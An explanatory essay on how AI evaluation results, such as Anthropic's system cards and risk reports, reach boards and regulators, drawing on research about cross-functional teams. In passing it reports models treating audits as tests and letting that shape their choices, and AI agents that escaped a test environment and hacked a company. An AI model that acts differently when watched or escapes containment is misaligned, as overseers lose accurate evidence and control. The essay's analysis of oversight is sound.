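# Reporting AI evaluation results to boards and governments: what cross-functional teams can teach

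## What is reported, by whom and to whom

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. AI developers run evaluations before they release a model, as do some outside organisations. The results then go to company directors, trustees, regulators, legislators and ministers, who had no part in the testing. These oversight bodies can approve, restrict or question what a developer does, but few of their members could repeat a test or check the analysis. Businesses have long had a smaller version of this problem in cross-functional teams, where people from different specialisms work on one task and need each other's information. Managers have advice for such teams, but whether it also helps a board or a ministry is an open question.

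On September 1, 2026, the developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair illustrates the difficulty. A researcher would report one of its results as AECI 161.98 (95% CI 158.20–169.00, n=46), compared with 159.46 for Claude Mythos 5 and 160.73 for Claude Opus 5. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic anchors the scale by giving an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, a score of 130. "CI" is an uncertainty interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and n is presumably the number of tests behind the score.

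A director who must vote on the release can do little with that line, because it doesn't show whether 162 is high, whether a rise of 2.5 points over Mythos 5 matters when the interval is almost 11 points wide, or what score would be a reason to vote no. A minister can do even less, having no colleague nearby to ask. Anthropic interpreted the result as above its older trend line but roughly on the trend since Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and so as no sign of a further speed-up. A board can use that interpretation, but someone first had to derive it from the figures. There is also little time to do this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, ten weeks later.

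### The usual advice, and when it distorts

The advice to cross-functional teams comes down to five practices:

1. Cut jargon, so that the accountant can follow the engineer.
2. Sort information by importance to the task.
3. Hide complex statistical procedures and show the result.
4. Interpret results, so that a figure arrives with its meaning.
5. Explain the difficult concepts that remain.

The list usually comes with charts, to show a complicated result at a glance. These practices are management custom, and the accounts that describe them cite little evidence that they work. Research on how teams share specialist knowledge has developed separately.

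Applying the five practices to the AECI line produces something like "Mythos 5.1 is slightly more capable than our previous best model, and progress is on trend." Anyone can understand that sentence, but it omits the interval, the number of tests and the scale.

Every summary leaves things out, so omission is not a fault in itself. A summary distorts the evidence when its omissions, wording or presentation would lead a reader to a different decision than the full evidence supports. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that information that changes nobody's action has, in a formal sense, no value. A summary can therefore leave such information out without harming the reader.

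The short sentence probably tells a director voting on release enough. Anthropic based its judgement about AI research chiefly on its staff's daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing their senior colleagues, and the interval on an index would hardly have changed that judgement. The sentence may not be enough for a minister assessing whether AI progress is speeding up. The top of the interval is 7 points above the estimate, while the three models differ by only 2.5 points, so "slightly" and "on trend" may both sound firmer than the figures justify.

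The same words can therefore distort for one reader and not for another. This makes the test awkward to apply, because people pass summaries on, and someone will use one for a decision its author never had in mind. Distortion can also be unintentional, and it can exaggerate a model's danger as easily as understate it.

### The main kinds of evaluation

How much a summary can safely leave out depends partly on the kind of test it summarizes. In an explainer for policymakers, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs alone from evaluations of what people can do with the model. It also warns that most of the measures are proxies. For example, evaluators do not carry out a biological attack to test whether a model helps with one.

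A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which evaluators grade every model in the same way. On a benchmark of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. That gap is large, but small differences on such tests mean little. When Anthropic updated the way it runs this benchmark, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed the order of these two older models. Anthropic does not consider the shifts meaningful, and a board would be wrong to read anything into them.

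Red-teaming usually means trying to break a model's safeguards as an adversary would. Anthropic also uses the word for exercises in which specialists develop a catastrophic scenario with a version of the model that has its safeguards removed, then rate how much it helped from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. No one gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

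In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model, but the people are hard to standardise. CSET cites a study of biological attack planning in which differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect success than access to a language model was. Anthropic's card describes a related exercise on a benign problem, protecting a crop against an engineered disease. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours. The best team without a plant specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise did not test that opinion.

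Tests of conduct look at what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies, ignores instructions, or helps with misuse. Anthropic runs automated audits for this and has another model score the transcripts. Models often recognise that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. The scorer found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) found the wording around this result confusing and objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good audit. OpenAI faced a related problem in September.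 Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Thresholds, system cards and risk reports

Evaluation results matter to an oversight body mostly because they help show whether a model has reached a threshold. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a law requires some action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1 in the system card). Another covers models that could stand in for the scarce experts a team would need to develop new weapons (CB-2), and a third covers models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically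 speed up AI progress.

These thresholds are defined in words, and Anthropic admits in the policy that it cannot yet give much detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them. Individual tests have numerical pass marks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where 0.80 counts as notable. On a test of designing DNA that slips past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met all five criteria for 1 pathogen out of 10, while the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires meeting them for all 10. Anthropic has no formula for turning these scores into a verdict. It judged from the results and the experts' reports that the model may have crossed CB-1 and had not crossed CB-2.

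Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the successor model also falls short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. In that model's human exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said the task was impossible in 16 hours without the model. Nothing in the policy means that 16 of 16 would have changed the outcome, but a director shown "14 of 16" might well suppose so.

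Developers report evaluation results in two kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. The card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, with a summary of about four pages. In a risk report, a developer uses evaluations and other evidence to argue for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are, taken together. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers its models and actions as of July 15. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that risk reports go further than system cards because they also assess marginal risk, roughly what one company's models add to existing risk, and give the company's reasons for going ahead. Someone who reads only the system card is therefore reading an amendment to an assessment made in another document. Some developers also publish a shorter document. OpenAI, for example, has a numbered safety overview of GPT-6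 Astra that refers readers to the full card for details.

### The chain from evaluator to oversight body

Evaluation results usually pass through several groups before they inform a decision, and information can be lost at each step. Evaluators run the test and write it up. A safety team combines many such write-ups into an assessment, executives receive a shortened version, and a board or government receives what the executives pass on or publish.

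The Mythos 5.1 card includes a finding from METR, an independent evaluator that had ten business days of access to the model. METR ran a few tests and otherwise relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. The model did markedly better than public Claude models on an AI research task with a clear numerical goal, which METR took as consistent with an above-trend increase in some relevant capabilities. It performed below expert level on two tasks that call for more judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and noted that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR (2026) explained that it drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off the final version. METR (2026) described the same arrangement in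 its summary for Mythos 5.2.

The body of the card includes METR's findings, the sources it relied on and the limit on its scope. In the executive summary, Anthropic wrote that the model's effect on Anthropic's research was in line with current trends and that METR's findings were consistent with this assessment. METR's main conclusion supports this, but the summary omits the above-trend result, the limit on METR's scope and how much of the evidence came from Anthropic. Including these details probably wouldn't change a director's vote on release, but it might change a vote on whether to pay for more outside testing.

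Simple errors also happen when findings are summarised. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on June 9, described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", but the rating in the underlying analysis was "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. The error overstated the risk, but it was not trivial, because Anthropic later raised its rating of this risk from very low to low in its August risk report, citing recent incidents.

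Later in the reporting chain, evidence is removed because it is sensitive. Anthropic redacted many of its internal measures of research speed from the public version of the August risk report, so outside readers have the conclusion without much of its supporting evidence. Definitions can also be reported incompletely. Under the scaling policy, a doubling in the rate of AI progress counts towards the research threshold if Anthropic observes it or expects it. In the September card, Anthropic wrote that the model had not crossed the threshold, partly because the company did "not observe" a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Someone who knew the rule only from that explanation would not think to ask whether Anthropic expected one. The explanation does not state what Anthropic expected at the time, so readers cannot tell from it whether the omission distorted anything.

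Company rules, along with any legal requirements, govern the last step in reporting. In April 2026 Anthropic changed its policy to require regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board. The change also lets the Trust request external review of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. GovAI notes that when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, both the board and the Trust must approve it.

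### How an oversight body differs from a team

Management writers sometimes compare a cross-functional team to a board of directors, since both bring together people of varied backgrounds. The comparison works well enough for how directors deal with each other, but much less well for how they deal with the people who report to them.

Members of a team see each other constantly, so they can soon ask about a poor explanation. A board or a parliamentary committee meets rarely and has to rely on the document, which may be out of date by then. METR published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but gave its observations as of September 23. On November 5, it had already released a fuller assessment of Anthropic's research, based on much more internal information.

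On a cross-functional team, an accountant who doubts the engineer's figure can ask for the spreadsheet, so the engineer can leave out the statistics for convenience. An oversight body usually cannot check the data. Ministers and regulators who work from public documents cannot see what has been redacted, and directors who could demand the raw results would mostly not know what to do with them.

Members of a team share a goal almost by definition, but a developer wants to release its model and a regulator may not share that aim. Anthropic's risk reports include the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and a government could accept every test result and still weigh the two differently. Informed outsiders already disagree with the company's judgments. Mowshowitz, for example, thought Anthropic was wrong to find that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the AI research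 threshold, days after METR had estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9. So when a developer's staff follow the fourth practice and interpret the results, they are an interested party, however honest they are.

Finally, the oversight body is responsible for the decision. Specialists on a cross-functional team advise and decide together, and share the blame if the product fails. Directors and ministers answer to shareholders, courts or voters for a choice based on someone else's reading of the evidence. If that reading leaves them only one reasonable option, they answer for a decision that the report's author has in practice made.

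## What research on cross-functional teams shows about sharing specialist knowledge

Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have studied how specialists in companies act on one another's findings. Most of these studies are about people who design and make products. The research was not meant to test the five practices, but it shows fairly clearly which difficulties better wording can remove.

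### Words, meanings and interests

For *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002), the management scholar Paul Carlile observed the four departments that created and produced a high-volume product. He concluded that specialists have put work into knowing things in a certain way, so they lose something when another department needs them to change. In *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004), he sorted the resulting difficulties by three kinds of boundary, which he called syntactic, semantic and pragmatic.

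At a syntactic boundary, people use different words. For example, an evaluator might report that a model has a "pass@1" of 0.4 on a set of 100 tasks. A director who doesn't know the term may not understand this, but would understand that the model solved 40 of the tasks on its first attempt. Carlile's remedy is a common language, which lets one side transfer what it knows to the other, and cutting jargon is a good way to create one.

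At a semantic boundary, people use the same word to mean different things. A lawyer probably thinks of a threshold as something like a speed limit. So when a safety team reports that a model "has not crossed the threshold", a lawyer on the board may picture a score safely below a line, although Anthropic's staff judge this from many results. Carlile's remedy is translation, in which each side finds out what the other means by the word and what depends on the difference. Plain language helps if the writer knows about the misreading, because one more sentence can prevent it. But the lawyer has no reason to ask about a word she already uses, as she would about an unfamiliar one, so the writer may not learn of the misreading.

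At a pragmatic boundary, people want different things. Suppose a regulator asks Anthropic to add five teams without the model to its crop-protection exercise. The regulator would get better evidence, but Anthropic would bear most of the burden, because the change would double the number of teams and might delay a release. The two sides can understand each other perfectly and still disagree, so plain language can make the disagreement easier to see but does not settle it. According to Carlile, the parties then have to negotiate, and each must be willing to change its own practice as well as ask for changes in the other's.

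A boundary between departments can also become harder to work across over time. In *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2004), Carlile used the word "price" as an example. Two departments may have used it for years without trouble, but when something new enters the market, they have to work out again what it covers and perhaps whose interests it serves. Such novelty is common in AI evaluation. After Anthropic changed how it runs its virology benchmark, a director who had learned to read the old scores needed someone to explain the new ones, even though the test had the same name.

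Carlile's main case in that paper was the market for passenger jet engines, which Pratt & Whitney dominated through the 1980s. In the early 1990s General Electric began selling engines at cost and earning its money from servicing them. It therefore needed engines that were easy to service, so it found ways for maintenance staff to meet design engineers and sometimes press for changes. Pratt & Whitney saw that servicing mattered and bought service companies, but it made money servicing General Electric's engines and mostly lost money servicing its own. In Carlile's reading, Pratt & Whitney had acquired the knowledge but had not used it to change its engines or organisation. This is one industry, described to illustrate a theory, and other causes may have contributed, but clearer memos from the service companies seem unlikely to have helped much.

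Kotlarsky, van den Hooff and Houtman, in *Are We on the Same Page?*, tried to measure the three boundaries. They surveyed staff of a large Dutch health research institute about their most important recent project, and 174 of the 533 people they approached completed the questionnaire. They measured how well each respondent's team worked as a "transactive memory system", roughly a team whose members have different expertise, trust each other's expertise and coordinate it well. Differences in vocabulary and in interests were each associated with a weaker system. Differences in meaning had no significant effect of their own, perhaps because respondents could report only the misunderstandings they had noticed.

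The survey also found that people who reported conflicting interests reported more trouble with both words and meanings. Kotlarsky and colleagues infer that the conflict causes the trouble, and warn that a common vocabulary won't help a team whose members have conflicting goals. Since the same people answered all the questions at one time, the data can't show which came first. But if they are right, a board that complains about technical language may have trouble following the report because its members distrust the reasons for releasing the model.

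### Product teams and production floors

In *Interpretive Barriers to Successful Product Innovation in Large Firms*, Dougherty (1992) examined why large firms have persistent trouble connecting what is technically possible with what the market wants. She found that departments had separate "thought worlds", each with its own way of making sense of a product, which kept people from combining their expertise. A glossary would not have solved this problem. The firms' established routines for developing products made it worse by hindering learning. Successful innovators overcame both barriers.

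The part about routines could serve as a warning to developers and regulators. A standard template for reporting evaluations makes it easy to compare a new model with the last one, which busy directors will like. But if the new model does something the template has no heading for, the routine may keep that finding out of the report.

Bechky (2003), in *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities*, studied engineers, technicians and assemblers on a production floor. She traced their misunderstandings to differences in their language, where they worked and how they thought of the product. An engineer may know a part mainly from a drawing and an assembler from fitting it, so they can agree on what to call it and still have different things in mind. Bechky found that people resolved such problems by offering solutions that drew on these differences in working context to create common ground.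 This could change how others understood the product, and it gave everyone a richer understanding of it.

Better wording deals with only one of Bechky's three causes. A director's idea of an AI model may come from using a chatbot to draft letters, while an evaluator's comes from watching a model work alone for hours on a programming task. They will picture different things when they read "The model completed the task." Watching the model work for an afternoon might help the director more than another page of definitions, though someone has to choose what the director sees.

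Wudaru and Prencipe (2026), in *Bridging representational gaps through identification*, reviewed earlier research and argued that team members often blame a dispute on each other's motives when it comes from seeing the problem differently. They also proposed that strong loyalty to one's own department widens these differences, while personal ties across departments narrow them. They have not tested these proposals. In AI oversight, the opposite mistake is also possible. A company that wants to sell its model does have a motive, and a regulator would be naive to put every dispute down to differing perspectives.

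Majchrzak, More and Faraj (2012), in *Transcending Knowledge Differences in Cross-Functional Teams*, followed three quite different teams over time and found that all three produced a solution without identifying, elaborating and confronting the differences between their specialisms. Members avoided personal conflict and quickly built rough intermediate versions of a solution together, which they were willing to change repeatedly. Each member took responsibility for putting what they knew into a form the group could use. The researchers called this transcending differences, as opposed to traversing them through long, laborious discussion.

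Three teams are enough to show that this is possible, but not how often it works or when it fails. They also provide some evidence that more explanation is not always better. A board can make decisions without first taking a course in statistics. However, the three teams were making something and could revise it as they learned more, while a board voting on a release mostly has to accept or refuse what others have made.

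### Boundary objects

The rough versions those teams built are related to what researchers call boundary objects. A boundary object is something that several groups use together, such as a drawing, a prototype or a parts list, with each group taking from it what matters to its own work. It has to be definite enough that the groups are all discussing the same thing, but open enough that each can interpret it in its own terms.

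*Objects of Collaboration* (Brubaker, Sheppard and colleagues, 2022) explains in detail Carlile's example of a large car manufacturer, where four groups were responsible for styling, the engine, climate control and safety. The stylists' traditional clay models did little to show how one group's choices would affect another's. A computer simulation of fluid flow showed these effects much better. If the engine group wanted more horsepower, the simulation calculated the engine dimensions, heat and weight that would result. The stylists could then see that the hood would have to slope differently, the climate control group that the front grill might have to be larger, and the safety group that the bumper might have to move. Because all four groups could enter their own requirements and see the consequences, they could bargain while changes were still cheap. The programme avoided major rework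 and launch delays.

An AI developer could do something similar with a draft release plan. Suppose a proposed filter for dangerous biology questions would wrongly block 2 ordinary requests in every 1,000. The safety team considers that a small drawback given the protection. The finance director multiplies it by 50 million requests a day and gets 100,000 blocked requests. A lawyer wonders whether any customers are hospitals. Each of them has learned something different and useful from the same line in a table, and if they can change the filter's setting and see the new figures, they have something to negotiate over.

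Researchers classify these objects by how people use them, so the same document can be a boundary object in one meeting and a formality in the next. Brubaker and colleagues spent two years at a turbomachinery manufacturer, where they observed 70 cross-functional meetings and conducted 52 interviews. People used some objects mainly to give meetings a routine. They used others to translate information between groups, which tended to lead to the joint discovery of a risk, an opportunity or a bottleneck. They used a third kind to negotiate or investigate together, which tended to lead to a jointly designed solution. The researchers did not report that routine use led to either result.

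A board may easily come to treat a system card as routine, noting it before every release and moving on. Even a director who reads it closely can't change an assumption and see the effect, as the car engineers could. METR's text in Anthropic's card was closer to a shared working object, since both organisations could work on it. But a board or minister sees such a text only after the organisations have finished negotiating it.

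An object also shows only what people have put into it. Brubaker and colleagues report that Pratt & Whitney missed two of the more than 600 interfaces between the parts of an engine it was developing for the Boeing 777 in the 1990s. Finding and fixing them added an estimated six months or more to development and 2 to 4 percent to the programme's budget.

### What only one member knows

Psychologists have studied in the laboratory why groups overlook things that one of their members knows. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports an experiment in which groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was designed to be clearly the best. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In another version, each student learned all of the best candidate's faults but only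 two of the eight good qualities, and different students learned different ones. Each group still had all the information among its members, but only 24% of groups chose the best candidate.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no member can see the best choice alone. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the information that all members had than of the information that only one had. The difference was two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared information made better decisions. It made no difference whether groups met in person or communicated by computer.

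Probability explains part of this, as Stasser and Titus showed in later work. If each person who knows a fact has a probability *p* of mentioning it, and *n* people know it, the chance that somebody mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a board has seven directors, only one of whom has a technical background, and *p* is 0.3. A point in the summary that all seven have read has a 92% chance of coming up. A weakness in the testing that only the technical director has noticed has a 30% chance. If a second technical director has noticed the same weakness, the chance rises to 51%. The model assumes that people speak up independently, which directors surely don't, but it shows how much more likely a fact is to be mentioned simply because more people know it.

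Appointing one expert to a board may therefore achieve less than it seems to. The model suggests that giving all seven directors the technical point before the meeting would help more, provided they understand it well enough to raise it. It also suggests that whoever writes the common summary has a lot of influence over what the board discusses, even if every director can read the full card.

A real board differs from these experiments in ways that can make the problem either worse or less serious. The students' facts were easy for anyone to understand, whereas a technical director has to explain her point as well as mention it, and may have no colleague who can confirm it. But her colleagues know who she is and can ask her directly. They may then simply adopt her view, so that the votes of seven directors reflect only one person's judgement. Researchers also design hidden profiles so that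 the unshared facts change the right answer, whereas in an ordinary release decision, what only the expert knows will often make no difference.

### Whether the findings carry over to oversight bodies

One objection to separating boards from teams is that a board is itself a cross-functional team, since its members owe duties to the same company and have to reach one decision together. Ordinary teams can also be less close-knit than the contrast with boards implies. At the Dutch institute that Kotlarsky and colleagues surveyed, projects lasted from half a day to four years, and membership shifted so much that the researchers could not say exactly who belonged to which team. Car stylists probably can't check an engineer's heat calculations either, and Carlile developed his idea of a pragmatic boundary because departments of the same firm want different things.

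The hidden-profile findings should therefore apply to directors' discussions with one another, though with some caution, since they come from laboratory groups with little at stake. Misunderstandings between directors and the evaluators who report to them are harder to catch than those in product design. Carlile notes that people build a common language through trial and error. In product design, if the stylists have misunderstood the engine group, the hood won't fit and somebody has to redo the work. A board that misreads an evaluation of biological risk may never find out, or may find out from a disaster. Models also change quickly. With a new one every ten weeks, a board that meets four times a year will see about five releases a year and may have to learn new tests for each.

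Regulators and ministers are even less like the teams in these studies. Carlile recommends resolving conflicting interests by developing common ones, and Wudaru and Prencipe expect trust and liking between specialists to help. Both are sensible aims inside a company, but a regulator who comes to share a developer's interests, or grows too fond of its staff, is no longer doing part of the job. Avoiding personal conflict worked well for the three teams that Majchrzak, More and Faraj studied, but it could be just as harmful if it kept an official from asking an awkward question.

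General Electric's experience is probably a better guide here. Its maintenance staff gained some power to press for design changes, so they did not have to rely on the engineers' goodwill or on a clear explanation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar power because it can request an external review of a risk report, and a law could give a regulator the power to demand a further test. Good communication helps officials use such powers well, because they have to understand a result to know what is missing from it.

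The finding that teams can succeed without spelling out all their differences also needs adjusting for people who answer to the public. A minister can leave most differences between evaluators and officials unexplored, as those teams did, but she needs to know about any that would change her decision, because she will have to defend it without the evaluators present.

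## Starting from the decision and putting the findings in order

To pick out the findings a minister needs, a report writer has to know what the minister is deciding, which the test results don't show. So before turning to the results, the writer lists the reader's decision, the options, the deadline, and the finding that would lead to a different choice.

### Writing down the decision

The US Environmental Protection Agency recommends something similar for pollution surveys. In its "data quality objectives" process, planners state the decision before anyone takes a soil sample. They also write a rule, such as "if the average lead level is above this figure, we clean up the site", and agree on how often they can tolerate each kind of mistake. Then they work out how many samples they need.

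An AI company could do the same. Suppose its directors must decide by March 12 whether to release a model now or delay it by four weeks to strengthen a safeguard. The delay would cost $40 million. A failure of the safeguard after release would cost the company $2 billion, and the extra work would prevent it. On cost alone, the directors should release the model now only if the probability of failure is below

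*p* = cost of delay ÷ cost of failure = $40 million ÷ $2,000 million = 2%.

An author who knows this figure can sort the evidence. If two evaluators disagree over whether the probability is 0.5% or 1%, their dispute can go in an appendix, because the directors would release the model either way. If the estimate is 1% but the uncertainty interval runs from 0.3% to 4%, the interval belongs on the first page, because further testing might change the decision.

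The break-even probability also depends on the reader. A regulator who counts harm to the public might put the cost of failure at $20 billion, which lowers her break-even probability to 0.2%. For her, an estimate of 1% is a reason to wait. She might also count what customers lose through the delay, which would raise her break-even probability again. An author writing one summary for both readers should therefore give the estimate and avoid calling the risk "acceptable".

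Few real decisions about AI come with numbers this good, and a made-up probability of catastrophe would only look precise. But the rule can be in words, such as "we will delay if an outside tester gets past the filter within a day," as long as someone writes it down before the results arrive.

Developers' safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks, ought to contain such rules. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal as a pair of thresholds, where a measure of the safeguards must reach one level if a measure of risk reaches another. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without measurable conditions. A report's author will therefore often have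 to ask the reader what would change the decision, or suggest an answer and see whether the reader objects.

The options need as much care as the rule, because there are usually more than two. A company can release a model with stricter safeguards, release it only to selected customers, or keep it for internal use. The options can also change quickly. On November 30, 2026, three weeks after Anthropic released its 5.2 models, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A director there now needs to know which finding would end the pause.

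A minister needs to know exactly what Anthropic has paused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026). A minister who is told only that "Anthropic has paused" may think she has more time to legislate than she does.

### What company boards receive

Directors sometimes receive a report after others have made the decision it covers. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, the company's experts draft each risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide on development and release. They send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. In the main exception, which GovAI described,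 a decision to proceed depends partly on marginal risk, and the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

A report to Anthropic's directors will not usually lead to a vote on a release. The directors can question a decision that executives have already made, approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, or, like any board, replace the executives. The Trust can request an external review of all or part of a risk report. An author who writes as though the directors were about to approve a model will probably leave out what they need for these other decisions, such as how the executives responded to staff objections.

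Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so it may release a model or two between reports. When there is an external review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so a board that meets in the second week will probably not have their comments. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

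Anthropic has changed the policy several times this year. In April it gave the Trust more power, but it has also narrowed its promise to share the unredacted risk report with staff. The February version (3.0) promised the report to all staff with regular clearance. The July version promises it to at least 200 employees, and the others with regular clearance get a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Those reasons are sound, but employees who have read the full report are among the few people who could tell a director that a summary omits something important.

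Two recent Anthropic documents show why an author should find out which finding matters to the reader. Under the policy, Anthropic must get an external review if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met this threshold, though it was uncertain. On November 10, it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

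For a trustee, though, the difference affects whether a review is compulsory. The policy requires a review when a model crosses the threshold, so the filing alone does not clearly trigger one. A summary that said "threshold met" could lead a trustee to expect a review that won't happen, while "threshold not met" would hide a good reason to request one.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides. A committee of the board can review leadership's decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse the decision. The advisory group can probably work from detailed results, but a board member would get more from a page explaining what the group recommended and whether leadership followed that advice.

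Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the company's plan when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability. The framework does not specify what the directors of Alphabet, the parent company, should receive.

These arrangements are better than most. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for risk governance was 20%, although a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, with Anthropic far ahead at 75%. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero for internal audit, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

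The researchers scored written commitments, which may not match what companies do, so a company with good habits and a vague framework would have scored badly. Anthropic also rewrote its policy two months later. Still, if a framework does not show who decides, whoever writes a report has to find out some other way, and an outsider may not be able to.

### What governments receive

Legal duties to report also differ in what the recipient can do with the information. The table compares the main arrangements. The fuller duties in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice.

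| | Who receives what | When | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The public: a safety framework and a report on each new model. The Office of Emergency Services: summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Model report by release; internal-use summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; no power to stop a release |
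| New York | The public: a safety framework. The state: incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union | The AI Office: a safety framework and a Model Report | Model Report by release, with a short extension in some cases | Demand information, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
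| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute: whatever access developers agree to | By agreement | None over release |

A report to California's officials under SB 53 is meant to provide evidence for later policy, since the law does not let them block a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of the law for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that legislators might have entrenched ineffective policies by acting too early, but would have left the public exposed by waiting. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies ways to check.

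That leaves California with two main decisions. The first is whether a company has broken its own framework. To decide that, officials need to see the company's promises beside its conduct. Even then, the question may be hard to settle because it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, as Stelling and colleagues note. The second decision is whether the state needs a stronger law. Legislators would learn more about that from comparable figures for several companies than from one company's assessment of its latest model.

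Ziosi lists several questions that California still has to settle, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should triage information about incidents. Triage is a serious problem for an emergency office that may receive a trivial report and an alarming one on the same day. The answers will also matter outside California, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

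The EU's Model Report comes closest to starting from the decision. A developer that signs the Code must explain to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, and how it decided to proceed. Officials can then watch for those conditions after release. Since August 2026 the Office has also had powers to act on what it learns, including restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market, although it cannot recover copies people have already downloaded.

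The United Kingdom has no comparable law. In *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Rough (2026) notes that the Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful developers but has not done so in government. The government has relied instead on measures such as safety summits and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after release.

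This arrangement came under strain after July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face. In a letter dated September 4, the chair of the science committee asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A law like California's would have given the developer a deadline for reporting any incident it covered. Later that month, the minister told another committee that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions (Narayan, 2026).

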